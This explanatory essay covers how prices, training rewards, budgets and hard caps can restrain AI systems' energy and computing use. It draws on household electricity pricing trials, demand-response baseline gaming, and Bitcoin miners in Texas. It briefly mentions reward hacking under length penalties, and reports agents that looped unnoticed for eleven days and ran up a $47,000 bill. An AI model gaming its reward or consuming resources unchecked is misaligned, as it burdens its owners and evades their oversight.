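# Steering AI systems' use of computing and energy with prices and rewards

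## How a price can reach an AI system

The people who build, sell and use AI systems can restrain the systems' use of electricity and computing time in two ways. They can set a hard limit (or cap), which is a fixed maximum enforced from outside, regardless of what the user would choose. Or they can attach a price-like signal, which is a charge, payment, reward or penalty that discourages using more of a resource without forbidding it. In a household, the main fuse is a hard limit on electricity and the tariff is a price-like signal. AI is more complicated because the model itself pays for nothing, and the several parties between it and the power station pay for different things.

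In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and that use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%. The agency expects total data centre use to roughly double by 2030. Our World in Data estimates that data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity and 5% of the United States', with AI-focused ones probably using around 2% of the US total.

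### Where the computing and electricity go

Most of this AI computing serves large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains such a model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

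Developers train AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform trillions of simple calculations per second. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent training run for a leading model at around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations on hundreds of thousands of these chips. The final run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models take many times as much computing as the final runs.

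Running a finished model is called inference. The model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens. *Pricing*, the price list of Claude's developer, Anthropic, estimates that a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. The model writes one token at a time, so a longer answer occupies the GPUs for longer. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

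AI agents use far more. An agent is a language model working in a loop. In the loop that Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes, the model evaluates the request, calls a tool (such as a web search or a computer command), receives the result and repeats. Each round adds to the text the model has to read. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites usage data from GitHub Copilot's coding agent in which the median request has 68,000 input tokens and only 247 output tokens. About 63,000 of the input tokens come from a cache, meaning that the server reuses earlier work instead of computing them afresh.

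Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured what such a loop draws. They ran a mid-sized model on 50 software-repair tasks, one at a time, on a server with two GPUs. A task took 2,989 kilojoules on average, or about 0.83 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The server averaged 1,406 watts. The GPUs accounted for 56% of that and the ordinary processors for 24%, with nearly all the rest going to fans, power conversion and other parts. GPU power jumped to about 800 watts while the model was generating text and fell to about 150 while it waited for a tool. (Cooling the building comes on top, which fits Ostrovsky's figure that less than half of an AI data centre's power reaches the chips.)

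A price per token is only a rough price on energy, because tokens are a decent proxy for energy only as long as nothing else changes. When Luo and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before answering, it produced 75% more tokens per problem on competition mathematics and 21% more on an easier set, while energy per token changed by less than 1%. The proxy is much less accurate across different kinds of work. A server running the lone coding agent used 63 times as much energy per token written as it did when handling many chat requests together. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) makes the general point that equal numbers of tokens need not impose equal physical costs.

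### Who pays for what

The price starts at the power grid, where the cost of supplying one more unit of electricity can change by the hour. The data-centre operator buys from the grid or from a utility, often under terms that pass on only part of those changes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes an Ohio tariff under which large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The tariff protects other customers from paying for power lines that turn out not to be needed, but it also means that cutting use below 85% doesn't lower that part of the operator's bill.

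Electricity is a small part of what the operator spends. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt US facility costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. It assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh, that average use is 71% of capacity, and that cooling and other overheads add 14%. On those assumptions, electricity costs roughly $590,000 a year per megawatt, or 7% of the total. Most of the rest is for chips and buildings, which the operator has already paid for.

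The next link is the AI developer, which may own data centres or rent computing from others. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Its contracts require it to pay Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion over several years, however much computing it uses. Until it passes those minimums, leaving a rented chip idle saves it no money.

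An idle chip still has an opportunity cost, which is the value given up by not running it for an hour. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it has, so its opportunity cost is probably high. For a rough market figure, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a rental price of $2.40 per GPU-hour and tests values between $1 and $4 an hour for the cost of an idle chip. If a GPU, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 2 kilowatts (a generous allowance for many chips), an hour's power costs about 17 cents at Epoch AI's electricity price.

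Customers mostly see a price per token. Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for its Claude Opus 5 model, and halves both rates for jobs that can wait. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription instead, so each additional token costs them nothing. Charging can also differ between users of the same product. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, a user who signs in with a pay-as-you-go key accumulates charges with no hard stop, while a colleague on a company seat pays nothing per token but eventually sees a message that the limit has been reached.

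None of these prices changes when the grid is short of power. Pyltsov and Zeng (2026) observe in *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* that customers pay a nearly constant rate per token or per GPU-hour. When a utility asks a data centre to cut back, the customers whose jobs slow down see no change in price, so they have no reason to volunteer the work they could most easily postpone.

A large rise in the price of electricity can have little effect on the price of using an AI agent. Suppose, for illustration, that a task uses 2 million tokens at $5 per million, for a bill of $10, and that running it takes 1 kWh of electricity, which costs 10 cents. If the price of electricity doubles, the bill rises by only 1%, to $10.10, even if every company in the supply chain passes on the whole increase.

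The energy figure in the example is invented but reasonable. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) estimates the energy use of its own AI agents from figures of 449 millijoules per token read and about 1 watt-hour per thousand tokens written. At those rates, 2 million tokens would need 0.25 kWh if the model only read them and 2.1 kWh if it wrote them all. The flat $5 is a bigger simplification, since written tokens cost five times as much and cached tokens a tenth as much.

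How much a customer would cut back depends on elasticity, the percentage change in use that follows a 1% change in price. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 1% higher bill would cut use by 0.5%. The electricity price would have to rise elevenfold to raise the bill by 10% on its own.

Increases of that size can happen in emergencies, at least in simulation. Pyltsov and Zeng modelled three data centres on a small test grid and restricted the power lines to one of them. The local electricity price rose from $57 to $2,413 per megawatt-hour, more than 40 times as high. If the customer bore the full increase, the $10 task would cost about 40% more, which the customer might well notice. So ordinary movements in the electricity price hardly matter to AI customers, and the rare extreme ones would matter only if somebody passed them on.

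Pyltsov and Zeng propose to do that by charging for computing at its shadow price. A shadow price is the cost per unit at which a user would choose to stay just within a given limit. If someone caps an agent's owner at 2 million tokens, and the owner would have stopped at exactly that point had tokens cost $8 per million, the shadow price of the cap is $8. If the owner never wanted 2 million tokens in the first place, it is zero. (In the simplest theory a cap and the matching price therefore lead to the same use, though they come apart when whoever sets them is unsure of costs and benefits.)

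In the simulation, when there was spare capacity, a million tokens of conversation cost 0.7 cents, nearly all of it for energy. When 60% of the GPUs at one site were out of action, the price rose to 40 cents, and about 28% of the jobs with no deadline dropped out because their owners had bid too little. The direction of this change is more informative than the exact prices, because this is a toy model with assumed bids and its prices leave out the cost of buying the chips.

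### Three channels for a signal

A model has no money and receives no bills. Its behavior depends on how its developer trained it and on the text it is given, so a cost signal can affect an AI system's consumption through only three channels.

One way is to bill an operator or customer. The model behaves as before, and any saving comes from people. An operator might turn machines down, or a customer might pick a cheaper model, postpone a job or decide not to run it. A bill can change spending substantially, but only once someone reads it. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe an engineering team that set four agents to work on research in late 2025. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team learned of it from a $47,000 bill. *Budgets*, a guide for Anthropic's customers (Avilla, 2026), warns of a similar problem on a smaller scale,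 in which an agent retries an unreliable test until morning.

A price can also reach an AI system through the reward used in training. A developer can subtract a little from the model's score for every token it writes, which is known as a length penalty, so that training favours shorter outputs. Nobody then has to monitor the model's token use after training. But the developer decides in advance how many tokens a correct answer is worth, and that value does not change when electricity is temporarily scarce. The penalty also risks reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measured reward but fails at what the reward was meant to measure.

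The remaining channel is text that the model reads while working, such as a price list, a budget or a running total of what it has spent. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a commercial version. The customer states how many tokens the whole job should take, and the model sees a countdown, which it can use to set priorities and finish in an orderly way. An operator can change such text from one minute to the next, which is impossible with a penalty from training, but the text's effect depends entirely on how the model responds to it.

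The countdown is advisory, but Anthropic also sells a hard limit, described in its *Session budgets*. The platform adds up the list price of everything an agent consumes and stops sending new requests to the model once the total reaches the customer's limit. A request already under way still finishes, so the bill can slightly exceed the limit. The session then pauses until the customer raises or removes the limit. This works whether or not the model accounts for cost.

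### The rational consumer as a yardstick

When economists predict that a higher price will reduce use, starting with the least valuable uses, they rely mainly on four assumptions about the buyer.

1. The consumer knows the price. For an agent's owner this is harder than it sounds, since the price per token is public but the number of tokens a task will need is not. Agents are poor at guessing it too. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five leading models, partway through tasks in four test environments, how much more they would spend. Every model in every environment guessed too low more often than too high.

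2. The consumer bears the cost. An employee using the company's account does not, and neither does a model. The economists' term for the resulting carelessness is moral hazard, which Ye and Tan apply to agents' unpredictable spending. They add that penalties after the fact are no use against an agent that exists for one task and then disappears.

3. The consumer compares the next unit's benefit with its price. A web search through Anthropic's service costs one cent plus tokens, so an agent acting for a rational buyer would run another search only if it expected the answer to improve by more than that. Staying under a budget is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent can do so without making any such comparison.

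4. The consumer responds consistently when the setting changes. Someone who gives up a marginal use at a certain price should do the same when the price appears in different words or units, or on a different kind of task. A model that learned brevity on mathematics problems may or may not carry it over to writing software.

Human buyers also fall short of this standard. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time and attention settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one, which he called satisficing. Ye and Tan model AI agents on this behavior. The owner sets an acceptable quality and a fixed budget rather than relying on the agent to weigh each additional token against its cost.

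## Households and firms paid to use less electricity

Household electricity is a good test of those four assumptions in real people, because utilities have run pricing experiments since the 1970s. Most households' rates don't rise on the few very hot afternoons or cold evenings when power is most expensive to supply. Utilities therefore arrange demand response, in which electricity users cut or shift their use when the grid is short of power. Users do this for payment, to avoid a charge or under contract. Some utilities charge a time-of-use rate, which is higher at fixed hours of the day. Others add a critical-peak price, which can be several times the normal rate but applies on only a few days a year, usually with a day's warning.

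### Appeals and prices in Kyoto

Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018), in *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, compared a critical-peak price with a simple request to use less electricity. They wrote to all 40,710 residential customers in one area of Kyoto prefecture, offering a free smart meter, a home display and 24,000 yen (about $240). After screening the volunteers, they randomly divided the remaining 691 households into groups.

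The experiment ran on 15 hot weekdays in the summer of 2012 and 21 cold ones the following winter. The afternoon before each of these days, 154 households received a message asking them to use less electricity during three peak hours. Another 384 learned that the price in those hours would rise from about 25 cents per kWh to 65, 85 or 105 cents, depending on the day. The remaining 153 households received neither message.

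The appeals cut households' peak use by 8% over the first three treatment days, by 3% over the next three, and by almost nothing after that. When the appeals resumed after a break of about three months, the effect returned to 8% and then faded again. Prices had a larger effect, and it lasted much longer. In summer, use fell by 14% at 65 cents, 15.4% at 85 cents and 16.6% at 105 cents. The cut had shrunk to 12% by the last summer treatment days, perhaps because they were in September, when people had less air conditioning to turn off. In winter, the cut was about as large at the end as at the beginning.

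Adding 40 cents to the normal price produced most of the response, cutting use by 14%. Adding another 40 cents cut it by less than three percentage points more. The reductions at the lowest and highest peak prices differ by just enough to be statistically significant, so the size of the increase had some effect. But the elasticity was only about −0.14, and a price more than four times the normal one reduced use by a sixth.

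In summer the price group also used 5.7% less in the three hours before and after the peak, so it wasn't simply moving its consumption to other times. In the months after prices returned to normal, it still used less than the control group, while the appeals group did not. In a follow-up survey, households in the price group reported new habits with air conditioners, heaters and washing machines, and there was no sign that they had bought more efficient appliances.

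Economists have also worried that a price might do lasting harm by turning an obligation into a transaction. The classic example is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten nurseries in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of them began fining parents 10 shekels (less than $3) for picking up a child more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups there roughly doubled, and stayed at that level after the nurseries dropped the fine.

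The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine let them buy the extra time with a clear conscience. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Before the fine, parents couldn't know how a nursery would treat people who were often late. The fine let them infer that nothing much worse would happen. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and ten nurseries is a small sample.

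I would not expect the nursery result to carry over to electricity very often.

A household running its air conditioner doesn't keep a staff member waiting at the door, and the Kyoto prices were high enough for households to feel the cost. It is riskier to put a token charge on something people already feel obliged to limit.

### Showing households what they use

Like the owner of an AI agent, a household can know the price of electricity and still have little idea how much it is using. *Knowledge is (Less) Power* (Jessoe and Rapson, 2013) tested whether a display showing electricity use in real time would help. Of the 437 Connecticut households studied in the summer of 2011, 207 were a control group with no price changes, 130 faced peak prices, and 100 faced the same prices and also got the display.

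There were six pricing events, each lasting two or four hours. The price rose by 50 cents per kWh with a day's notice in three of them, and by $1.25 with 30 minutes' notice in the other three. Jessoe and Rapson gave each household an account holding $100, subtracted the extra charges from it and let the household keep what was left.

With a day's notice, households without a display cut their use by 7% and those with one cut it by 17%. With 30 minutes' notice, households without a display didn't cut their use at all, and the 8% cut by those with one was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The price increase with 30 minutes' notice was more than twice as large but reduced use less, presumably because many people were out or couldn't rearrange their afternoon in time.

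The display seems to have done more than remind people of the price. Both groups received the same alerts by phone, email or text, and among households that confirmed receiving them, those with displays still cut their electricity use more. Jessoe and Rapson think people learned from the display which appliances use the most power. Households that had looked at it most often responded more, although they may have been more motivated to begin with.

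The sample was small, and 28 of the 100 households in the display group dropped out, compared with 6 of the 130 with prices alone. The percentages above count these dropouts in their original groups, which probably makes the display look less effective than it was.

### Pooling the trials

Results vary widely between experiments like these, and several researchers have tried to combine them. In an early survey of 15 experiments, Faruqui and Sergici found that time-of-use rates reduced peak demand by 3–6%. Critical-peak prices reduced it by 13–20%, or by 27–44% when combined with enabling technology such as smart thermostats.

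Faruqui, Sergici and Warner (2017), in *Arcturus 2.0*, extended the collection to 337 pricing treatments from 63 pilots in nine countries. They argued that much of the disagreement disappears once one allows for the ratio between the peak price and the off-peak price. Their fitted equation, written as a percentage cut in peak use, is:

cut = 1.1 + 6.5 × ln(price ratio)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With enabling technology, the 6.5 becomes 11.1. A peak price twice the off-peak price therefore cuts peak use by about 5%, and one four times as high cuts it by about 10%. With technology the cuts are 9% and 16%. Each further doubling of the ratio adds the same 4.5 percentage points (or 7.7 with technology), so the second doubling costs customers much more than the first for the same result. (Faruqui and colleagues also write that a 10% higher ratio cuts peak use by 6.5%, but that is a slip.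 Their equation gives about 0.6 percentage points.)

These figures may be too high for a whole population. Customers had chosen to join in 84% of the treatments, and the cut was about four percentage points smaller where the utility enrolled people by default. According to a footnote, the regression also leaves out results that were not statistically significant, which would push the estimates up.

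A newer and more careful analysis, *Different Prices for Different Slices* (Kahn-Lang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), pooled 140 treatment groups from 39 papers on US households. It excluded studies that had fewer than 500 customers or simply compared people who had opted in with people who hadn't. The average cut in peak demand was 16%, or 12% in the studies with the best designs. But this estimate is less certain. Individual results ranged from increases in demand to cuts of more than 50%, and the confidence interval around the average includes both zero and 40%.

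Kahn-Lang and colleagues found that under everyday time-of-use rates, an extra 10 cents per kWh at peak times was associated with a further cut of 1.3 percentage points in electricity use. They found no such trend for critical-peak events. All of the event prices were at least 30 cents above the normal rate, so the lack of a trend is consistent with Kyoto, where households responded strongly to the first big increase and only slightly to the next. The finding fits less well with the smooth curve in *Arcturus 2.0*.

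The evidence on displays is also less clear than the Connecticut experiment suggests. Across the pooled studies, real-time information was associated with an extra cut of about six percentage points in everyday peak use, but with no detectable extra cut during critical events. Equipment that could control appliances was associated with an extra cut of 22 percentage points in peak demand.

In the pooled studies, enrolling customers by default raised enrolment by about 80 percentage points, but the average participant cut peak use by about nine points less. The total reduction across all customers was still about three points larger, so some of the people who had never chosen the rate must have responded to it.

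### Thermostats and chargers that respond by themselves

The pooled figures can't show whether control equipment helps by making responding easier or by making it unnecessary. Bailey, Brown and colleagues separated the two explanations in a 17-month trial with a Canadian utility (*Take the Load Off*, 2025).

Each household was offered one of three programmes at random, and 603 accepted. All of them could earn money by using less electricity during three-hour events, which came about three times a month on days that varied between households. In the manual programme, people had to turn things down themselves. In the second, the utility installed controllers on heaters, water tanks or car chargers, and people could operate them from a phone. In the third, the utility used the same controllers to turn the devices down automatically unless the household pressed a button to stop it.

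The automated homes cut their electricity use by 26.3%. The homes with phone-operated controllers cut theirs by 4.8%, no better than the 5.3% in the manual programme. On event days when nobody opened the app, the automated homes still saved about 22%, while the others saved about 2%.

The size of the reward made no detectable difference. A household that halved its use earned C$3 in a normal event and C$6 in a high-reward event, or roughly C$1.11 and C$2.22 per kWh saved. Those rates are generous for electricity, but they add up to only a few dollars an evening, which evidently wasn't worth most people's attention.

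The automated result is closer to a hard limit with an opt-out than to a strong response to price, because the utility decided when to cut and by how much, and the household could only object. The payment helps persuade people to accept this arrangement. Electricity use also jumped after each event as water tanks reheated and cars resumed charging, which a grid operator would need to manage.

Automation can respond to a price more directly. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studied a feature that the thermostat company Ecobee introduced in Ontario, where most households already paid time-of-use rates. The thermostat cools the home before the expensive hours, then lets it warm slightly. The owner chooses, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much comfort to give up to save money.

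The researchers used data from 2,133 thermostats. Ecobee had encouraged the owners of 1,319 randomly chosen thermostats to turn the feature on. The feature reduced the air conditioner's running time between 11 am and 5 pm by about 44 minutes a day, or 88%. On average, indoor temperatures were only 0.20–0.25 degrees further from what the owner preferred, and two-thirds of households noticed no loss of comfort because they were usually out. People occasionally overrode the thermostat, but few turned the feature off.

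The saving was worth 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. Hardly anyone would adjust a thermostat every afternoon for that, but a thermostat that adjusts itself takes no effort from its owner, so even a small price difference is worth acting on. It behaves more like a rational consumer than its owner does, because Ecobee programmed it to compare prices and the owner set once how much comfort was worth.

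People will also program their equipment themselves when the task is easy enough. *Field Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Pricing on Residential Electricity Conservation* describes a two-year trial with 280 Texas households, in which critical-peak prices cut electricity use by 14%. Nearly three-quarters of the reduction came from air conditioning. In a companion trial of cheap night-time electricity, households responded strongly by setting equipment in advance to run at night.

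Electric cars look ideal for this kind of automation, since many stay plugged in for longer than they need to charge. In *AI in Charge*, Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues studied a tariff under which software controls charging in response to wholesale electricity prices. They found that the tariff reduced household demand during peak hours by 42%. They randomised the payments for joining, so the figure is best read as the effect on households that such a payment could persuade to join.

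Getting people to join can be the hard part. In *If you build it, they may not come*, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) tested managed charging on all of the more than 12,000 eligible electric-car households served by a California utility, instead of starting with volunteers. They invited some of these households to enroll for an incentive of $40, $20, $5 or nothing per month. Few enrolled, even at the higher amounts. Across everyone invited, the researchers could rule out even a modest effect on electricity use.

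These results are consistent. A charger that follows prices can shift a lot of electricity use once its owner has handed over control, but a utility that looks only at those owners will overestimate how much everyone else will shift. *Residential EV Charging Flexibility Experiment* (Brown, 2026), a trial registered in August, will compare automated and behavioural programmes while varying the incentives for each, which should help show how much money it takes to get people to enrol.

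### Paying for cuts that never happened

A peak price needs only a meter, because the customer pays for what it uses. Paying a customer to use less is harder, because the utility has to know how much that customer would have used otherwise. Nobody can observe this amount, so the utility estimates it from past use. The payment depends on this estimate, called the baseline, minus actual use.

A firm can therefore earn money by raising its baseline. Suppose a factory normally draws 10 megawatts (MW) between 5 pm and 8 pm, and the grid operator sets the baseline by averaging the factory's use over the previous five working days.

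1. For five days, the factory draws 14 MW during those hours.
2. The operator averages the five days and sets the baseline at 14 MW.
3. On the sixth day, the operator asks for a reduction, and the factory goes back to its usual 10 MW.
4. The operator subtracts 10 from 14 and pays the factory for cutting 4 MW.

At $500 per megawatt-hour (MWh), three hours of this supposed reduction earns the factory $6,000. The factory used an extra 60 MWh to inflate the baseline, which cost $3,000 at $50 per MWh, so it makes a profit of $3,000. The grid gets no relief on the sixth day and had to supply more power on the five days before. An honest factory that really cut its use from 10 MW to 7 would receive only $4,500 and would lose some production.

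In 2012 and 2013, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission brought cases of this kind against two paper mills in Maine, Rumford Paper and Lincoln Paper and Tissue. It accused them of running their own generators less than usual, and so buying more from the grid, while the grid operator was measuring their baselines. The commission said the mills then went back to generating their own power and collected payments for the apparent reduction. Rumford settled for a $10 million penalty and returned about $2.8 million. Lincoln contested the accusation, and the commission ordered it to pay a $5 million penalty.

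The third case involved Enerwise, a company that arranged demand response for the Camden Yards stadium complex in Baltimore. The stadium lights were turned on when nobody needed them so that turning them off would count as a reduction in electricity use. Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty to settle the case.

A baseline can also be wrong when nobody cheats. A family that goes on holiday uses less than its baseline and earns a reward for a cut it would have made anyway, while a family with visitors may try hard to use less and still earn nothing.

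In their Canadian trial, Bailey and colleagues set each household's baseline as its average use in the same hours over the previous five weekdays, excluding days with events. As a precaution, they didn't tell participants the formula. They also gave no more than 21 hours' notice, so that nobody would know an event was coming while the baseline was still being set. The formula is easier to keep secret from households earning a few dollars than from a paper mill earning millions, which has a strong incentive to work it out and can afford to hire someone to do it.

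## Bitcoin miners in Texas and the value of AI computing

Before agreeing to use less electricity, a Bitcoin miner can look up what its lost production is worth, whereas a paper mill has to estimate it. Miners run warehouses full of specialised computers that guess the solution to a numerical puzzle, and the Bitcoin network rewards them roughly in proportion to how many guesses they make. Miners measure speed in terahashes per second (TH/s), or trillions of guesses per second. The hashprice is the revenue a miner can expect from running 1 TH/s for a day.

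A miner can use the hashprice and a machine's power draw to calculate the electricity price above which running the machine loses money. Suppose the hashprice is $0.15 and the machine draws 30 watts per TH/s, roughly what a good machine needed in the early 2020s.

1. Over a day, 30 watts adds up to 0.72 kWh.
2. That electricity earns $0.15, or 20.8 cents per kWh.
3. The machine therefore earns about $208 per MWh.

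If electricity costs more than $208, the miner loses money by running and should switch off. The machine's purchase price doesn't matter, because the miner has already paid it. An old machine that needs 100 watts per TH/s should stop at about $62. Both thresholds double if the hashprice doubles.

### What Texas miners pay for power

Many of the largest Bitcoin mines are in Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates most of the state's grid, and large users there can face two very different charges.

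The wholesale price of electricity in Texas changes throughout the day. Majumder, Aravena and Xie (2024), in *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*, report that it averaged $65 per MWh between spring and autumn 2022, with a standard deviation of $137. It is usually low but occasionally very high. A miner that has bought power in advance at a fixed price can still care about the wholesale price if its contract lets it sell back unused power.

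The other is the coincident-peak charge, which pays for the transmission network. Each month from June through September, ERCOT finds the 15-minute interval with the highest demand on the whole grid. A large customer's average draw in those four intervals determines its transmission bill for the following year. The 2025 rate was $68.55 per kilowatt, or $68,550 per megawatt. The four intervals total one hour, so a miner that runs through all of them effectively pays $68,550 per MWh, about a thousand times the average wholesale price.

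Nobody knows which interval will count until the month is over, so miners have to forecast the peaks and switch off more often than strictly necessary. If a machine earns $208 per MWh and its power costs $65, each idle hour costs the miner $143 per megawatt in lost profit. At that rate, the miner could switch off for 479 hours, or almost four hours every day from June to September, before the lost profit exceeded the transmission charge avoided.

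The wholesale price alone would stop the same machine much less often. In 2025 it exceeded $200 per MWh in ERCOT's central zone for only 178 quarter-hours, or about 45 hours. Collins (2026) presented this figure, from a review by the consultancy Charles River Associates, to ERCOT's board in *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response*.

### How miners responded

Majumder (2026) tested whether miners behave as these calculations predict in *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners*. ERCOT supplied confidential hourly figures for the total load of large flexible users, mostly miners, in three zones. The 29,635 hourly observations run from January 2021 to December 2022, though no zone's data cover the whole period.

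Plotting load against price would be misleading because mines are big enough to raise the price by running, and a hot afternoon can affect both price and load. Majumder therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that move a price for reasons unconnected with the miners' own decisions. One was wind, because electricity gets cheaper when it blows hard across Texas, whatever the miners are doing. The method estimates how much of the change in price comes from the wind, then measures how load responds to that part alone. The Bitcoin price is the instrument for the hashprice.

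This method works only if wind affects mining load solely through the electricity price, and the Bitcoin price affects it solely through mining revenue. The second assumption is less likely to hold, since a high Bitcoin price also encourages companies to install more machines. Majumder adjusted for this growth using the highest load each zone had previously reached outside summer afternoons.

Miners cut back when electricity became more expensive, but how much depended on what they were earning. The elasticity was about −0.5 when the hashprice was at its 25th percentile, about −0.3 at the median, and close to zero at the 75th percentile. Doubling the electricity price cuts load by 29% at an elasticity of −0.5 and by 19% at −0.3. Kyoto's households had an elasticity of about −0.14, so miners were far more responsive than those households when the hashprice was low and less responsive when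 it was high.

These elasticities apply once the price is high enough for some machines to be near their break-even point. Below that price, nearly all machines are already running, so a slightly lower price changes nothing. Majumder's preferred estimates come from a subset of hours with similar forecasts for demand and renewable power, which leaves out many of the hours when electricity was cheap. At a hashprice of $0.15, the elasticity was −0.12 across all hours and −0.30 in the subset. The subset estimate is more relevant to a grid operator interested in expensive hours, but it describes only 29% of the data.

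Miners also responded to the coincident-peak charge. Between noon and 7 pm in summer, when the peaks usually occur, mining load was lower than it would otherwise have been, by about 9% in 2021 and about 39% in 2022. Some of this was a response to wholesale prices. In Majumder's preferred model, which controls for wholesale prices and mining revenue, the estimated cut was about 25% in 2022 and almost none in 2021.

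On those summer afternoons, load fell further as demand on the grid approached its monthly maximum, even after allowing for the wholesale price, though it fell less when the hashprice was high. Majumder found no such pattern on summer nights or in other seasons, which makes it more likely that miners were avoiding the charge. The earlier paper by Majumder and colleagues also supports this explanation. Miners cut back as much in June, August and September 2022 as in July, although day-ahead prices in those three months were not especially high.

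That paper also found no short-term relationship between mining load and the Bitcoin price, apparently contradicting the newer result. But it compared each day's electricity use with an index of the Bitcoin price's recent momentum, while the newer study focused on times when electricity was expensive. Mining revenue should matter mainly at those times, because miners run at full capacity when electricity is cheap, whether Bitcoin is up or down.

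The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Majumder could not see individual machines or the miners' contracts, and the hashprice data are daily while the electricity prices are hourly. Some of the load may belong to companies that don't mine Bitcoin. A zone's load also fell to zero in some hours, and zero has no logarithm, so Majumder added 0.0001 MW to every reading. This gives complete shutdowns a lot of influence over the estimates.

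More recent data suggest that miners still respond to power prices. In figures that ERCOT presented in January 2026, mines barely responded to prices below about $50 per MWh but clearly cut their load as prices rose above $88. That would fit a 30-watt machine if the hashprice had fallen to about 6 cents. An operator that had planned around the $208 threshold would have expected the mines to cut back at a much higher price than they did.

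### Large cuts at the wrong hour

A strong response to a price helps the grid only if the price is high when electricity is scarce. Texas now has so much solar power that supply is often tightest in the evening, when total demand has started to fall but solar output has fallen faster. Net load, which is total demand minus wind and solar output, is high in those hours. But the coincident-peak charge is based on total demand, and all four of the 2025 peaks fell between 5 pm and 5.30 pm.

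The review that Collins presented compared the two times on 24 summer days in 2024. Customers of all kinds, including miners, cut their use by an average of 3,509 MW in the hour ending at 5 pm, but by only 1,331 MW in the hour when net load peaked, usually between 7 pm and 9 pm. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because ERCOT had chosen days with cuts of at least 2,500 MW in the earlier hour. But a sample of household programmes showed the same pattern on 20 June 2023, a day ERCOT had picked for its high net load. Households used 25% less than their baseline in the hour ending at 5 pm and 3.5% less in the hour ending at 8 pm.

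The customers are doing what the charge rewards. The charge is meant to divide up the cost of power lines, not to signal when electricity is scarce. The Public Utility Commission of Texas is reviewing it, so the incentive that drives most of the state's demand response could change.

Miners' sensitivity to price causes a different problem in ERCOT's Emergency Response Service, which pays customers to stand ready to cut their load in an emergency. Miners accounted for 64% of the capacity that ERCOT bought for the winter of 2025–26. When ERCOT last called on the service, on 6 September 2023, 60% of the participating resources had cut their load before the instruction arrived.

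Those cuts helped the grid, but ERCOT was paying for some reductions that high prices would have produced anyway. Operators couldn't order those same reductions again. Miners' low bids also push down the fee for everyone else. The fee for early weekday mornings in winter fell from $26.87 per megawatt in 2024–25 to $11.92 a year later.

A recent Texas law, Senate Bill 6, addresses this by separating the two kinds of response. It requires a new emergency service for customers that use at least 75 MW, and excludes those that already reduce their use in response to wholesale prices.

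### What an hour of AI computing is worth

The miner's calculation also works for a GPU. Suppose the GPU rents for $2 an hour and draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. It uses 1 MWh in 1,000 hours and earns $2,000 in that time. Its owner should keep it running until electricity costs $2,000 per MWh, almost ten times the price that stops the Bitcoin machine.

Both inputs are round numbers. The $2.40 hourly rental price and 2-kilowatt draw used earlier give $1,200 per MWh. Contracts for whole data centres give results in the same range. Modo Energy, a research firm, reports that Microsoft's agreement with the data-centre company IREN is worth $9.7 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. Another provider, Nebius, reports $20–25 million a year per megawatt for four large deals. Averaged over every hour of the year, that is about $1,100 per MWh for IREN and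 $2,300–2,900 for Nebius.

At such values, the wholesale price would rarely make an AI data centre stop, but the coincident-peak charge might. If idling a GPU forgoes $2,000 and saves $65 of electricity per MWh, its owner could shut it down for about 35 hours a year before the net loss exceeded the charge. One hour on each of the 24 days in ERCOT's comparison would fit within that limit. A data centre with good forecasts could therefore profit from avoiding the peaks, as long as its customers tolerated the interruptions and the GPUs restarted quickly.

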